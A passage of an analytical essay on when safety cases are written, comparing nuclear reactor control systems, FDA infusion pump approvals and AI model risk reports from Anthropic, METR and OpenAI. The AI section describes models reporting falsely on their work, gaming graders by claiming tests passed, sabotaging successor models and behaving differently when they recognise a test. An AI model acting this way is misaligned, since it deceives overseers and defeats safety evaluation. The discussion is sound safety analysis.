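The control systems clearly contributed to the delay, but it's hard to tell how much. Dalton (2014), in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*, put the project about seven years behind schedule and named verification of the control system documents as one reason. The project was already about three years late in 2009, a delay that a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* attributes to welding problems and a backlog of earlier work. The control systems may therefore account for some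 of the four years lost between 2009 and 2014, but are unlikely to account for all of them. STUK's *Finnish report on nuclear safety* (2013) also lists challenges with subcontractors, quality assurance and safety culture.

The plant did not get its operating licence until 7 March 2019, as Dalton (2019) reports in *Finland Government Grants Operating Licence For Olkiluoto-3 EPR*. After approving the architecture, STUK had moved on to the technical details of the control systems, which may also have caused some of the later delay.

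### France: an attempt at proof after the fact

French experts examined AREVA's platform in detail in 2004 and 2005 and were broadly satisfied. They took much longer to reach a conclusion about the complete architecture. IRSN's timeline of the assessment starts in November 2006 and includes a warning letter to EDF, apparently sent by August 2008. The regulator's standing group of reactor experts met on 18 June 2009 to consider the architecture.

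*Avis relatif à l'examen de l'architecture générale du contrôle-commande du réacteur EPR* (Groupe permanent d'experts pour les réacteurs nucléaires, 2009) found the reactor's instrumentation and control architecture complex and in need of extra safeguards. It also found that EDF had not shown Siemens's platform to be suitable for its safety functions. Because Siemens had not designed the platform for nuclear safety, EDF would have to prove "a posteriori", by analysis, that it was good enough. In effect, the group was asking for a retrospective safety case for a component before its first use in the reactor.

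IRSN (2011) acknowledges that the industrial platform had a good record elsewhere, but the French experts still wanted EDF to check each component against the relevant standards. The Nimrod's owners, by contrast, had treated the aircraft's good record as a reason not to examine it closely.

On 15 October 2009 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, told EDF that it had not demonstrated the safety of Siemens's platform, and asked for more justification and a study of alternative designs. EDF sent more evidence, but ASN was still not convinced. On 9 July 2010 it asked for a modification that EDF had been considering since late 2009 (ASN, 2010). EDF would duplicate some of the protection functions of Siemens's platform on AREVA's platform, so that the reactor could cope if Siemens's platform failed. EDF had also committed to adding lights and buttons to a backup panel that did not depend on computers.

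ASN (2012) lifted its reservations on 16 April 2012, two and a half years after its letter to EDF. It let EDF continue deploying the system but planned to examine the detailed design before the reactor could start up. EDF had tried to justify the platform it had already chosen, as critics expect with a late safety case, but the regulator still made it change the design. ASN did not say how much, if any, of Flamanville 3's delay came from the argument over the controls. The plant also had unrelated problems, including irregularities in the steel of its reactor vessel head (Nuclear Engineering International).

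### What the delay cost

The three regulators made public their disagreement with the designers on 2 November 2009, in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They said that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence, and that AREVA and the companies planning to run the reactors had agreed to change the design.

| | Britain | Olkiluoto 3 | Flamanville 3 |
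|---|---|---|---|
| State of construction | Not started | Under way since August 2005 | Under way |
| Formal objection | 16 April 2009 | Letter of December 2008, after complaints from that spring | 15 October 2009, after earlier warnings |
| Main change | Non-computerised backup and one-way communication | Clearer separation of systems and a non-digital backup | Protection functions duplicated on AREVA's platform, extra manual controls |
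| Regulator satisfied with the architecture | 2010, with some actions outstanding | April 2014, with further analysis required | April 2012, with the detailed design still to be examined |

The last row of the table compares slightly different kinds of decision, so it probably overstates how much faster early assessment was. In 2010 HSE was closing an issue about a design that still had to get through the rest of the assessment, while STUK and ASN were deciding about equipment that people were waiting to install. STUK and ASN had good reason to ask for more detail, and some of the extra years in Finland and France probably went into work that Britain had postponed.

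The regulators did not publish a price for the modifications, so we can't compare the cost of adding the backup to a half-built plant with the cost of adding it to a design on paper. But we can roughly estimate the cost of waiting. A company waiting for an answer in Britain mostly had to pay its engineers. The Finnish plant had a fixed price of €3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*. If the builders had spent that much by 2014 and were paying 5% interest, both assumptions, each year of waiting would have cost them €150 million, before counting any lost electricity.

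At Olkiluoto, keeping a nearly finished power station idle probably cost more than changing the control system. A late change can therefore be expensive even when nobody has built the part that needs changing, because the rest of the plant is already built and sits idle in the meantime.

Late design can also damage the structure. In October 2009, inspectors at Flamanville 3 found that workers were fitting pipes for radioactive waste water without any specified tolerances, although concrete would soon cover the pipes. ASN (2010) later found that most of the pipes were in the concrete and that EDF's designers still hadn't issued the tolerances. Correcting any misplaced pipes would mean breaking the concrete.

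### How much was due to timing?

National rules may also explain the different solutions. AREVA's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009) said that nobody had called the reactor's safety into question and that the company was making adaptations "to meet local standards". This explanation has some merit. HSE relied heavily on probability estimates, which made the original reliability claims a serious problem in Britain. Its contractor also saw too little evidence that the two platforms were different enough, whereas the French experts found the difference satisfactory.

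Like Flamanville 3, Olkiluoto 3 was well under construction, yet its plans included a non-digital backup. Construction therefore can't have ruled one out in general, and doesn't by itself explain why EDF made a more modest modification in France. The French experts attributed the differences between EPRs mainly to regulation and industrial circumstances. They also noted that no foreign version obviously answered all their questions about Flamanville 3, so it would be wrong to treat the British solution as an ideal that France could no longer adopt.

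AREVA's explanation is less convincing for the original problem, because local standards can't easily account for it. Three regulators with different rules all found that the control and protection systems were too closely connected. But the regulators were in contact, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. French and Finnish inspectors had exchanged warnings and made joint visits since 2004, according to Enerzine, and HSE also sent its April 2009 letter to the French regulator.

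Britain benefited from this exchange. HSE could point to the Finnish backup as a practicable solution partly because Finland had started first. By the time HSE sent its formal letter, STUK had been pressing AREVA for about a year. HSE would probably have found the problem anyway, since its inspectors had already recorded observations on related safety principles in March 2008. But persuading the companies to pay for a backup might have been harder if they had not already planned one for Olkiluoto.

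## Infusion pumps: cases written for approval and a method for writing them during design

An infusion pump delivers measured doses of a fluid, such as insulin, a painkiller or liquid food, into a patient's body. American hospitals and other healthcare providers had more than two million of them in 2006, according to a market estimate in the *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), a report by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA decides whether new medical devices may go on sale in the United States. A company that makes infusion pumps usually sends the FDA its safety case when the pump is almost ready to sell, whereas British inspectors read the EPR's safety case while the British reactor was still a design.

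### Why the FDA asked for safety cases

From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among them, while Simmons's *FDA Calls for Reducing Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) gives more than 700. A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, and users probably made some of the errors. But manufacturers also recalled pumps 87 times in those five years. The FDA put 14 of these recalls in its most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

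Many of the faults came from the design. One pump had a "key bounce" problem, so it occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two, and a nurse who entered 10 could get 100. A key's contacts may touch several times within a few milliseconds when someone presses it, and the software has to count these touches as one press. On other pumps, the screen didn't make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and confusing the two could make a dose wrong by a factor of about 2.2. A designer could have prevented either fault cheaply before the pumps went on sale.

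The FDA had mostly dealt with such faults one at a time, and the same ones kept coming back. On 23 April 2010 it published draft guidance asking makers for much more information about design. A week later it demanded that one maker, Baxter, recall and destroy all 200,000 Colleague pumps in use in the country because the company had long failed to correct serious problems with them, as Medical Device Network reports.

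The FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that makers submit a "safety assurance case", the agency's term for a safety case. The agency had already tried the idea in what its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) calls beta testing. Most infusion pumps reach the market through "510(k)" clearance, for which the maker has to show that the new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. This comparison gives little assurance if the older pump has a bad keypad. In a safety case, the maker has to argue that it has dealt with the new pump's own hazards. The FDA lists four broad ones: delivering the drug wrongly, delivering the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns and electric shocks. It also gives eight tables of more specific hazards and their possible causes, including failed protection against key bounce.

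The guidance isn't legally binding, although in 2010 the FDA said it intended to turn the draft into a regulation. A maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. But the FDA decides whether to clear a pump, so most makers had good reason to follow its recommendations.

### When the makers wrote them

The FDA told pump makers that safety cases are "best developed in parallel with the development of the device", partly because making a finished design safe may cost more. It offered to meet makers before they formally applied, and said that makers had benefited from such meetings. But it also told companies to write a safety case when they modified a pump that had none. Applications typically concern changes to an earlier pump, so many of the first cases were probably retrospective. Most of the design would already have been in service, though the modified pump was still waiting for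 clearance.

No published figures seem to exist on when pump makers began their safety cases, or on how often a case led to a change in the pump. A reviewer would struggle to tell from the finished argument whether the maker began it in the first month of the project or the last.

The nearest evidence is *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018), which reports interviews with nine people working on medical devices, railways, cars and aircraft. Two were assessors at an American federal agency. Seven of the nine recommended starting the safety case early, and one described doing so on an aerospace project. Cheng and colleagues remark that experts keep recommending this but engineers rarely do it. They interviewed only nine of the 45 people they invited, so this is an informed impression rather than a measured rate.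 One of the assessors valued safety cases mainly because they helped manufacturers and regulators understand each other, which a case written at the last minute can also do.

### What the critics object to

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson complains that engineers start safety work too late and concentrate on compliance instead of building safety in. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why the system is safe. Anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe can nearly always find supporting evidence, because most systems work most of the time. Finding evidence against that conclusion usually takes a deliberate search.

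Suppose a pump's zero key bounces once in every 2,000 presses (the figures in this example are invented). A tester who presses the key 200 times to confirm that it works has about a 90% chance of seeing no fault. If staff on a busy ward press the key 100 times a day, it will bounce about once every three weeks. The tester would probably find the fault within an hour by trying to make the keypad fail, using worn keys, sticky keys and very quick presses.

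If the tester finds the bounce in a prototype, an engineer can correct the software that afternoon. Once the design is complete, the same discovery may delay the launch, and colleagues will want to hear that it was a fluke. Hawkins lists both this bias and the lost chance to influence the design among Leveson's criticisms. A third complaint is wasted effort. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time on elaborate arguments that a system is safe and very little time making it safe.

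Kelly, who developed much of the method for writing safety cases, also criticized how people used them. In 2003 he wrote that safety arguments were often poorly communicated. Habli and colleagues cite his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?* for another fault, an imbalance in skills between the people who develop safety cases and the people who assess them. If the developers are much more skilled, they can get a weak argument past an assessor who doesn't know what to ask. This could happen at any stage of a project, but it would be especially damaging in the FDA's system, where the assessor may be the first outsider to read the argument.

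### The reply that practice is at fault

Leveson's critics and supporters both cite the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's account, the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to it. But Haddon-Cave, who wrote the report, wanted to keep safety cases as "an aid to thinking". Hawkins agrees, and thinks the existing concepts and notations are good enough but people need a better process for using them.

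In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread that began with a newspaper article, an engineer describes a rail project that employed 50 people for three years. People came and went, and the safety case helped those who remained make sure they had covered everything. The engineer agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias but thinks it is just as common under other kinds of regulation, since a company working through a list of detailed rules also wants to finish it.

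I find this reply only partly convincing. The writer of a safety case can choose its argument, but has little choice under a rule that keypads must ignore repeated signals within a set time. Some of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed also worried that manufacturers could use this flexibility to leave out awkward aspects of safety. And if competent people keep misusing a method in the same way, the method is probably partly to blame.

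One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) says Leveson's claim is that people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe under a safety case regime than under one where they tick off specific precautions. He accepts that this may be true, at least in the American oil industry, but objects to explaining it by confirmation bias. Settling the matter would require comparing the two kinds of regime, and finding that some safety cases are biased wouldn't be enough.

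### Hawkins's insulin pump

Hawkins illustrates his method with a simplified insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which he treats as a proposition to test. He defines the pump as the one in the design document, routine use as what the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" as meaning that the risk from every hazard is ALARP. He then divides the claim into three, one for each hazard in the log: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection.

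Under Kelly's earlier method, the author would keep dividing claims until each one rested on evidence. Hawkins makes the author stop after every level and ask how the argument so far could be wrong. He wants the people writing the case to do this themselves, because if they leave it to reviewers they will tend to think only about what supports their case. They can respond to a challenge in five ways: rebut it, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence in a doubtful item, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for trouble. For the first level of the insulin pump's argument, the challenges and responses are:

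| What might be wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| The factory's pump differs from the design document | Reasons for confidence in the engineers who wrote the document and in how they checked and updated it |
| Someone modifies the pump after sale | Rebuttal: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People don't follow the user's guide | An operational argument from the manual, training and audits of use |
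| The hazard log is incomplete | Reasons for confidence in how the team looked for hazards, and a system for reporting new ones |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add the hazard to the log and a claim about it to the argument |

The operational argument comes from earlier work on insulin pumps. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) separate patients whom medical staff supervise from those who use the pump on their own. For children at home, for example, the argument relies on training materials for parents and on follow-up every three months. Follow-up records can't exist before the pump is in use, but the designers can state early what the operators will have to show.

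When the team has carried out its responses, it moves down to the next level and repeats the exercise. It records the challenges, including those it rebutted, so readers can see what it considered. Independent reviewers look at the case at project milestones, and may know of problems with other pumps that the team has missed. Once the pump is in use, its owners watch for evidence against the case. If they find any, they may have to restrict or stop use of the pump while someone works out how much of the argument still holds.

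Some of the responses in the example look weak. The FDA's list includes patients tampering with a pump's settings at home, which a test of whether someone can modify the pump may not cover. Even with the allergic reaction added, the log has no entry for burns or electric shocks. Hawkins simplified the example, so the omission doesn't show a flaw in a real pump. But a team with that log could truthfully argue that qualified people had followed a rigorous process for finding hazards. The team could find the missing entries in a few minutes by comparing the log with the FDA's list.

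### From an allergic reaction to a different seal

The allergic reaction is the only new hazard in Hawkins's example, and the team learns of it from experience with earlier pumps. The team adds the hazard to the log and adds a fourth claim to the argument, that "Risk of allergic reaction to materials is adequately addressed". Hawkins leaves the support for this claim to later rounds, so the challenge has not changed the pump at this point.

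The next round might go like this, with details that are invented except for the top claim:

- Claim: the team has adequately addressed the risk of allergic reaction to materials.
  - Claim: no part that touches the patient or the insulin contains natural rubber latex. Evidence: the suppliers' lists of materials.
  - Claim: the adhesive doesn't irritate skin when worn for three days. Evidence: a planned trial with volunteers.
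  - Claim: the insulin doesn't draw harmful chemicals out of the pump. Evidence: planned laboratory tests.

The team then stops to look for challenges to its argument, reads the suppliers' lists and finds latex in a small seal. The first of the three supporting claims is therefore false, so the team has to either change the pump's design by using a different seal or find another way to control the risk.

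While the seal is still being designed, the designer can specify another rubber. Someone must check that the new rubber doesn't absorb insulin and weaken the dose, which the FDA also lists as a hazard. Once the pump is finished, changing the rubber may require new tooling, repeated tests and possibly a new application for clearance. Printing "contains latex" on the box would be much cheaper. A late safety case might then correctly treat the label as enough to make the risk ALARP, even though patients who never see the box would still be at risk.

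Hawkins wants teams to follow his method alongside development, but his example reads more like a case written after design. It defines the pump as the device "as shipped to wholesalers", and the pre-release test results are already available. Nothing he does with the example depends on the design being unfinished. He also leaves validation on more complex systems, and by independent developers, to future work. The example shows how to search an argument for faults, but the reason for doing so early is still the general point that drawings are cheaper to change than products.

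### Searching early and searching late

Starting a safety case early doesn't by itself make anyone look for faults. A company designing its fifth insulin pump may assume from the first day that it will be as safe as the previous four. Its engineers could fill the hazard log with familiar entries, plan tests they expect to pass, and issue a preliminary safety case on time. Hawkins's pauses should help, but the same people raise the challenges and answer them. His advice to ignore trivial challenges is sensible, but it also lets them decide which challenges are trivial.

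Writing a safety case after design can involve a search for faults, as the inspection of Sizewell A's boilers did. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, says he would trust safety cases more if "pitiless" reviewers with no stake in the system always examined them, and more still if the writers had to argue that the system was unsafe. A team could do this with a finished pump by assuming that it will give the wrong dose and trying to make that happen. People who write a safety case late may also have better evidence. FDA reviewers check the arguments in safety cases against reports from pumps already on the market, and these reports accumulate only while the pumps are in use.

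Hospital staff have tried writing safety cases for clinical pathways, the sequences of steps in caring for particular patient groups. A team led by Liberati (2023) studied the first documented attempt, using 143 interviews and 13 safety cases that clinical teams had written. The pathways were presumably already in service, so these cases were retrospective. The staff welcomed the idea, and writing the cases helped them identify hazards, but they found the work difficult.

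Starting early therefore mainly makes the problems a team finds cheaper to fix. How many it finds depends on how hard it looks, who else looks, and what they know about similar systems. I suspect that for most pumps a hostile review of a nearly finished design would do more good than a complacent safety case begun two years earlier, though the best time for a hostile review would be while the design was still on paper.

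### What the studies measured

None of the published research discussed here compares accidents or injuries under early and late safety cases, or compares similar systems with and without safety cases. Habli and colleagues describe a 2017 review by Rinehart that collected claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. The review relied on interviews about people's own experience and on published literature, very little of which was systematic empirical work. Other authors have reported on large projects that used safety cases successfully, but Habli and colleagues consider these reports little more than detailed anecdotes.

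Cheng and colleagues also asked their interviewees to rate the importance of safety cases' benefits from one to five. Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety both averaged 3.86. Only three of the nine had mentioned rigorous thinking in their interviews, but those three included both software developers. The ratings reflect what a few people with experience of safety cases value about them, and aren't evidence that anyone's system became safer. Liberati's study is much larger and examined the safety cases themselves, but interviews and documents can't establish whether fewer patients came to harm.

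Hobbs did run an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the structure of the safety argument they write. Even a clear answer would concern only the quality of documents. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and Kelly (2016) reviewed practice across several industries, and Habli and colleagues also cite this review when noting the lack of empirical evaluation. The offshore companies' figures for expected deaths are closer to a measure of safety, but they are only estimates.

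Habli and colleagues don't take this as evidence that safety cases fail. Few other safety methods have better evidence, and companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, such as detailed rules, and in what circumstances. They suggest starting by observing how engineers write and use safety cases. For example, an observer in a pump company could record how often a challenge to the argument led someone to change a drawing.

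Infusion pumps might also allow a rough comparison of outcomes. The FDA has records of recalls and adverse events for every maker, and knows which makers asked to discuss their safety cases before applying. Researchers could compare the pumps of makers who approached the FDA early with those of makers who approached it late. This would be more informative than a simple count before and after 2014, which could also reflect the FDA's other efforts. It had offered to check makers' software, threatened to inspect factories before clearance and tried to educate users. Careful companies are more likely to approach the FDA early, however, and their pumps would probably have fewer recalls anyway. Researchers could partly allow for this by comparing each company's pumps with its own earlier models.

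## AI models: safety arguments written after training

A developer who finds that an AI model gives false accounts of its own work cannot fix the problem by replacing a part, as an engineer can replace an insulin pump's seal after finding latex in it. The behaviour came out of training without anyone writing it into the model, so the developer has to change the training or build protection around the model. Most of the early safety arguments for frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far) were about models that had already been trained.

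### What counts as design

The design of an AI model involves at least five kinds of decision. The developer first chooses the data. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that it filtered the data to reduce personal information and used classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, to limit harmful content. The model then goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict large bodies of data and acquires most of its knowledge, and the result is called the base model. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and receives rewards for completing them, so much of the design consists of choosing the tasks and deciding how to grade them. If a grader gives full marks to any answer that ends with "all tests passed", the model may learn to write that whether or not it ran the tests.

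The other two kinds of decision concern the model's surroundings. Safeguards include programs that monitor the model's behavior, filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on the tools it can use. The conditions of release determine who may use the model and for what.

Training choices can affect a model's safety. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. The company credits changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also trained Astra so that, after training, staff can make the model's refusals stricter for users who look high-risk.

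Once training is over, the developer can revise some of these decisions much more easily than others:

| Part of the design | What the developer can still do with a finished model |
|---|---|
| Data | Nothing, short of training a new model on different data |
| Pre-training | Repeat it at great expense, or keep the base model |
| Reinforcement learning | Train the model further, or return to the base model and use different tasks and grading |
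| Safeguards | Add, tighten or remove them |
| Conditions of release | Limit access, delay the release or cancel it |

A finished model is therefore easier to change than a finished aircraft. But the remedies at the bottom of the table usually cost least, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to prefer them even when the fault came from something higher in the table. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent because the recipe was in its training data. Further reinforcement learning can teach the model to refuse, and a filter can catch most of the questions. But the knowledge probably remains, and a user who finds the right wording may still get it out. Leaving the recipe out of the training data might have been more reliable.

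### Early proposals

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues published one of the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases. It dealt with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the proposal ties each case to a "deployment window" and concentrates on deployment decisions. Clymer and colleagues also said, however, that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training.

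"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes several ways to argue that an AI model won't cause a catastrophe. A developer may be able to argue that the model is incapable of causing one, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that it would not try to cause one even if it could. For very advanced models, the paper considers relying on the judgement of other AI systems that people already have good reason to trust.

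The argument from inability is the simplest, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote a template for applying it to cyberattacks. The template breaks the danger down into particular kinds of attack and supports a claim that the model adds no risk with results from tests the model failed. Feakins and colleagues object that one such claim goes straight to the evidence without an argument in between. The missing step matters because failing hacking exercises shows that a model can't carry out a real attack only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers got the model's best performance out of it.

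It made sense to write the safety case at the point of deployment when the main worry was misuse by outsiders, because they can't misuse a model that is still in the laboratory. But an inability argument, which claims that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm, gives the developer little help with design. If tests show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, the developer can release it. Otherwise the argument no longer holds and the developer needs a different one.

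Developers can no longer use the inability argument in some areas. OpenAI classes its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as having reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, the top level in the company's own scheme. A safety case for such a model has to rely on safeguards or on how the model behaves. The Institute's researchers had already sketched a case based on controlling a model that might misbehave. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also included safety cases in their safety policies.

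### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and an updated version, Opus 4.1, that August. On 28 October it published a "pilot sabotage risk report" on them. Anthropic (2025) gives 20 August as the cutoff for evidence and 26 October as the date the text was finished. The public had been using Opus 4 for five months by then, so the report was a retrospective safety argument of the in-service kind.

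*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers sabotage by the model itself, for instance if Opus 4 planted a flaw in the software that researchers use to test later models. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions will contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The argument relies on two general points. Opus 4 probably has no consistent dangerous goals, based on evidence about how it behaves, and it probably lacks the ability to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed, based on evidence about what it can do. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues had only moderate confidence in these points and did not think they were enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one by one.

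No decision depended on the report's conclusion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, required an argument of this kind only for a model above a certain level of ability in AI research. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below that level, and called the report "not currently load-bearing". No decision had depended on the Nimrod's safety case either, but the people involved in that case were supposed to be making one, whereas Anthropic said openly that it was practising.

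Anthropic also asked for criticism. Two members of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety work, wrote an internal review. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an external one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that its staff received drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials, and followed up on the arguments. They had more access than in any of their earlier evaluations, and they agreed with the conclusion. An outside adviser had also signed off the Nimrod's safety case, but the adviser's staff had not read the reports.

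There is no sign that the report led to any change in Opus 4, which is unsurprising because it concluded that the risk was very low. That also makes it a weak test of whether late safety arguments can change a model. Few people expected a 2025 model to cause a catastrophe, so neither Anthropic nor METR had to deliver bad news about a product on sale. The procedure did change, because Anthropic now had a format for such reports and outsiders had an argument they could attack.

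The report also claimed that its assessment would apply to later models within a specified scope. Reusing the assessment saves work if the later models are similar in the ways that matter. But it also applies a safety argument made for one design to another, and with an AI model it may be hard to tell from the outside which similarities matter.

### Reports since then

Anthropic soon repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It sent METR a sabotage risk report dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. The review came about a month after the model's release, compared with five months the previous time.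 Opus 4.6 was still already on sale when Anthropic revised the report.

Also in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and made "risk reports" one of its main elements. These assess several models at a given date instead of following a single launch. The first covers Opus 4.6 and everything less capable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises part of the report's argument about AI systems that do AI research for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It also cites METR's earlier finding that answers to surveys like the one Anthropic used tend to be poorly calibrated.

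These are useful criticisms of a document from February, but the version METR reviewed was current as of 27 April, and by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR notes that neither the report nor its review applies to that model. A ten-week review of an AI model may end after the model has been superseded, whereas a safety review of an old reactor could take years and still describe the same reactor.

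The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a "Safety and Security Model Report" on each model with systemic risk, roughly one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm to society. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the 2024 proposal. Staff test each model before deployment, for example on whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. They then record why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that judgement. The record must therefore contain a safety argument and a list of ways it might fail, which is more than many of the military safety cases contained.

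OpenAI will update a model report if it has good reason to think something has seriously undermined the original judgement, such as further training that makes the model more capable, or a serious incident. At least every six months, it will also decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is sensible as long as the new model arrives, but if the company cancels the launch, the old model stays in use without an updated report.

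OpenAI says it may also assess risks during development, so the model report isn't purely retrospective. If the risks are too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards, but the framework doesn't require training to stop.

Developers also use new models inside the company before releasing them, where the models may write software and help with research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) therefore assesses companies instead of individual models. It covers the AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Internal use may be more dangerous than public use for the kind of sabotage that Anthropic worried about, since that is where a model can tamper with its successors. A safety argument finished on the day of release may be in time for public use, but it comes after that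 risk has begun.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think this approach has drifted from what safety cases are for. They want testing of finished models to be one part of an argument that covers the system's whole life. They think developers now argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it, when they should be able to argue that it is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept a test at the end as sufficient, and they compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but nobody considers an engine safe merely because the test aircraft didn't crash.

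To show the alternative, they work through the danger that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

1. The ability comes from the pre-training data, and the data are too vast for developers to remove it completely.
2. Developers can train the model on human preferences so that it refuses dangerous requests, but some users will get round the refusals.
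3. Developers can then train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, which reduces the remaining risk.
4. Someone with responsibility for the risk decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects. Training on human preferences can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, for example.

Feakins and colleagues put this hazard and a second one, deceptive behaviour by the model, into a GSN diagram. They list measures under each for development, deployment and after deployment. A team that filled in the development branch honestly would have to say what it had done about the data, which the cyber template does not cover. This is the critique's best point, because the data are the part of the design that nobody can change later.

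The diagram is only an illustration. Its evidence is published research, some of it on other models, and the authors don't claim that it led anyone to design a model differently. Habli, one of the three, also co-wrote the survey that found almost no systematic evidence on whether safety cases improve safety in any industry. So the critique shows that AI developers have departed from established practice, but not that following it would make their models safer.

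The comparison with engines also has limits. An engine designer can explain why a blade of a certain thickness will survive a bird strike, but nobody can yet work out from training data and grading rules how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A developer might make careful decisions at every stage and still end up with a model that conceals its mistakes, and only testing the model would reveal this. Safety cases for AI models therefore have to rely more on evidence from the finished system than those for engines do. This reliance on testing helps the critics in one respect, though, because AI tests are in some ways less trustworthy than engine tests. Unlike an engine, a model sometimes behaves differently when it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in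 only one test in 1,000.

One of the weaker criticisms concerns the separate "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues suggested in a paper on open problems for AI safety cases. The York researchers object that this splits up a process whose parts affect each other. But British defence projects also issue separate reports at separate stages, and the objection works only if developers never connect the pretraining case with the later ones.

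The paper also notes that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity of the harm infinite, and it suggests the ALARP principle as a possible solution. It's hard to see how ALARP helps, since no precaution could cost grossly more than an infinite loss. Anyone who applies it to such a risk will have to put a finite value on the loss or set a limit on the probability instead.

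### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks that having to argue that a model is safe would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers, which is the same concern about confirmation bias that Leveson raises. He would prefer that they collect evidence about the risks and publish it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. In their view, a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so it already does what he wants. This answers the charge that safety cases distract from gathering evidence. It answers the charge of bias less well, since a team can gather evidence throughout development with its conclusion already in mind.

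Clymer replies instead that he expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says that working on safety cases taught him to worry about faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. He found this gap while trying to justify safety, though he was writing about models in general and had no launch at stake. He and his colleagues had also suggested that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The York authors dismiss this because the British military rejected risk cases, but the military rejected Haddon-Cave's plan to simplify the safety case and rename it a "risk case". Clymer's risk case is an opposing argument, which is much closer to what safety engineers want when they ask for hostile reviewers.

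Greenblatt also thinks that if very capable models arrive within a few years, companies are unlikely to be able to make a convincing safety case for them, and unlikely to slow down voluntarily when they can't. In that situation, companies would bypass the safety case, and a frank account of the risks would be more useful. Clymer now agrees that risk reports are the better format for now. Anthropic's choice of title suggests that practice is moving the same way, although an author can be as eager to conclude "very low risk" as to conclude "safe".

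### How far the Nimrod comparison holds

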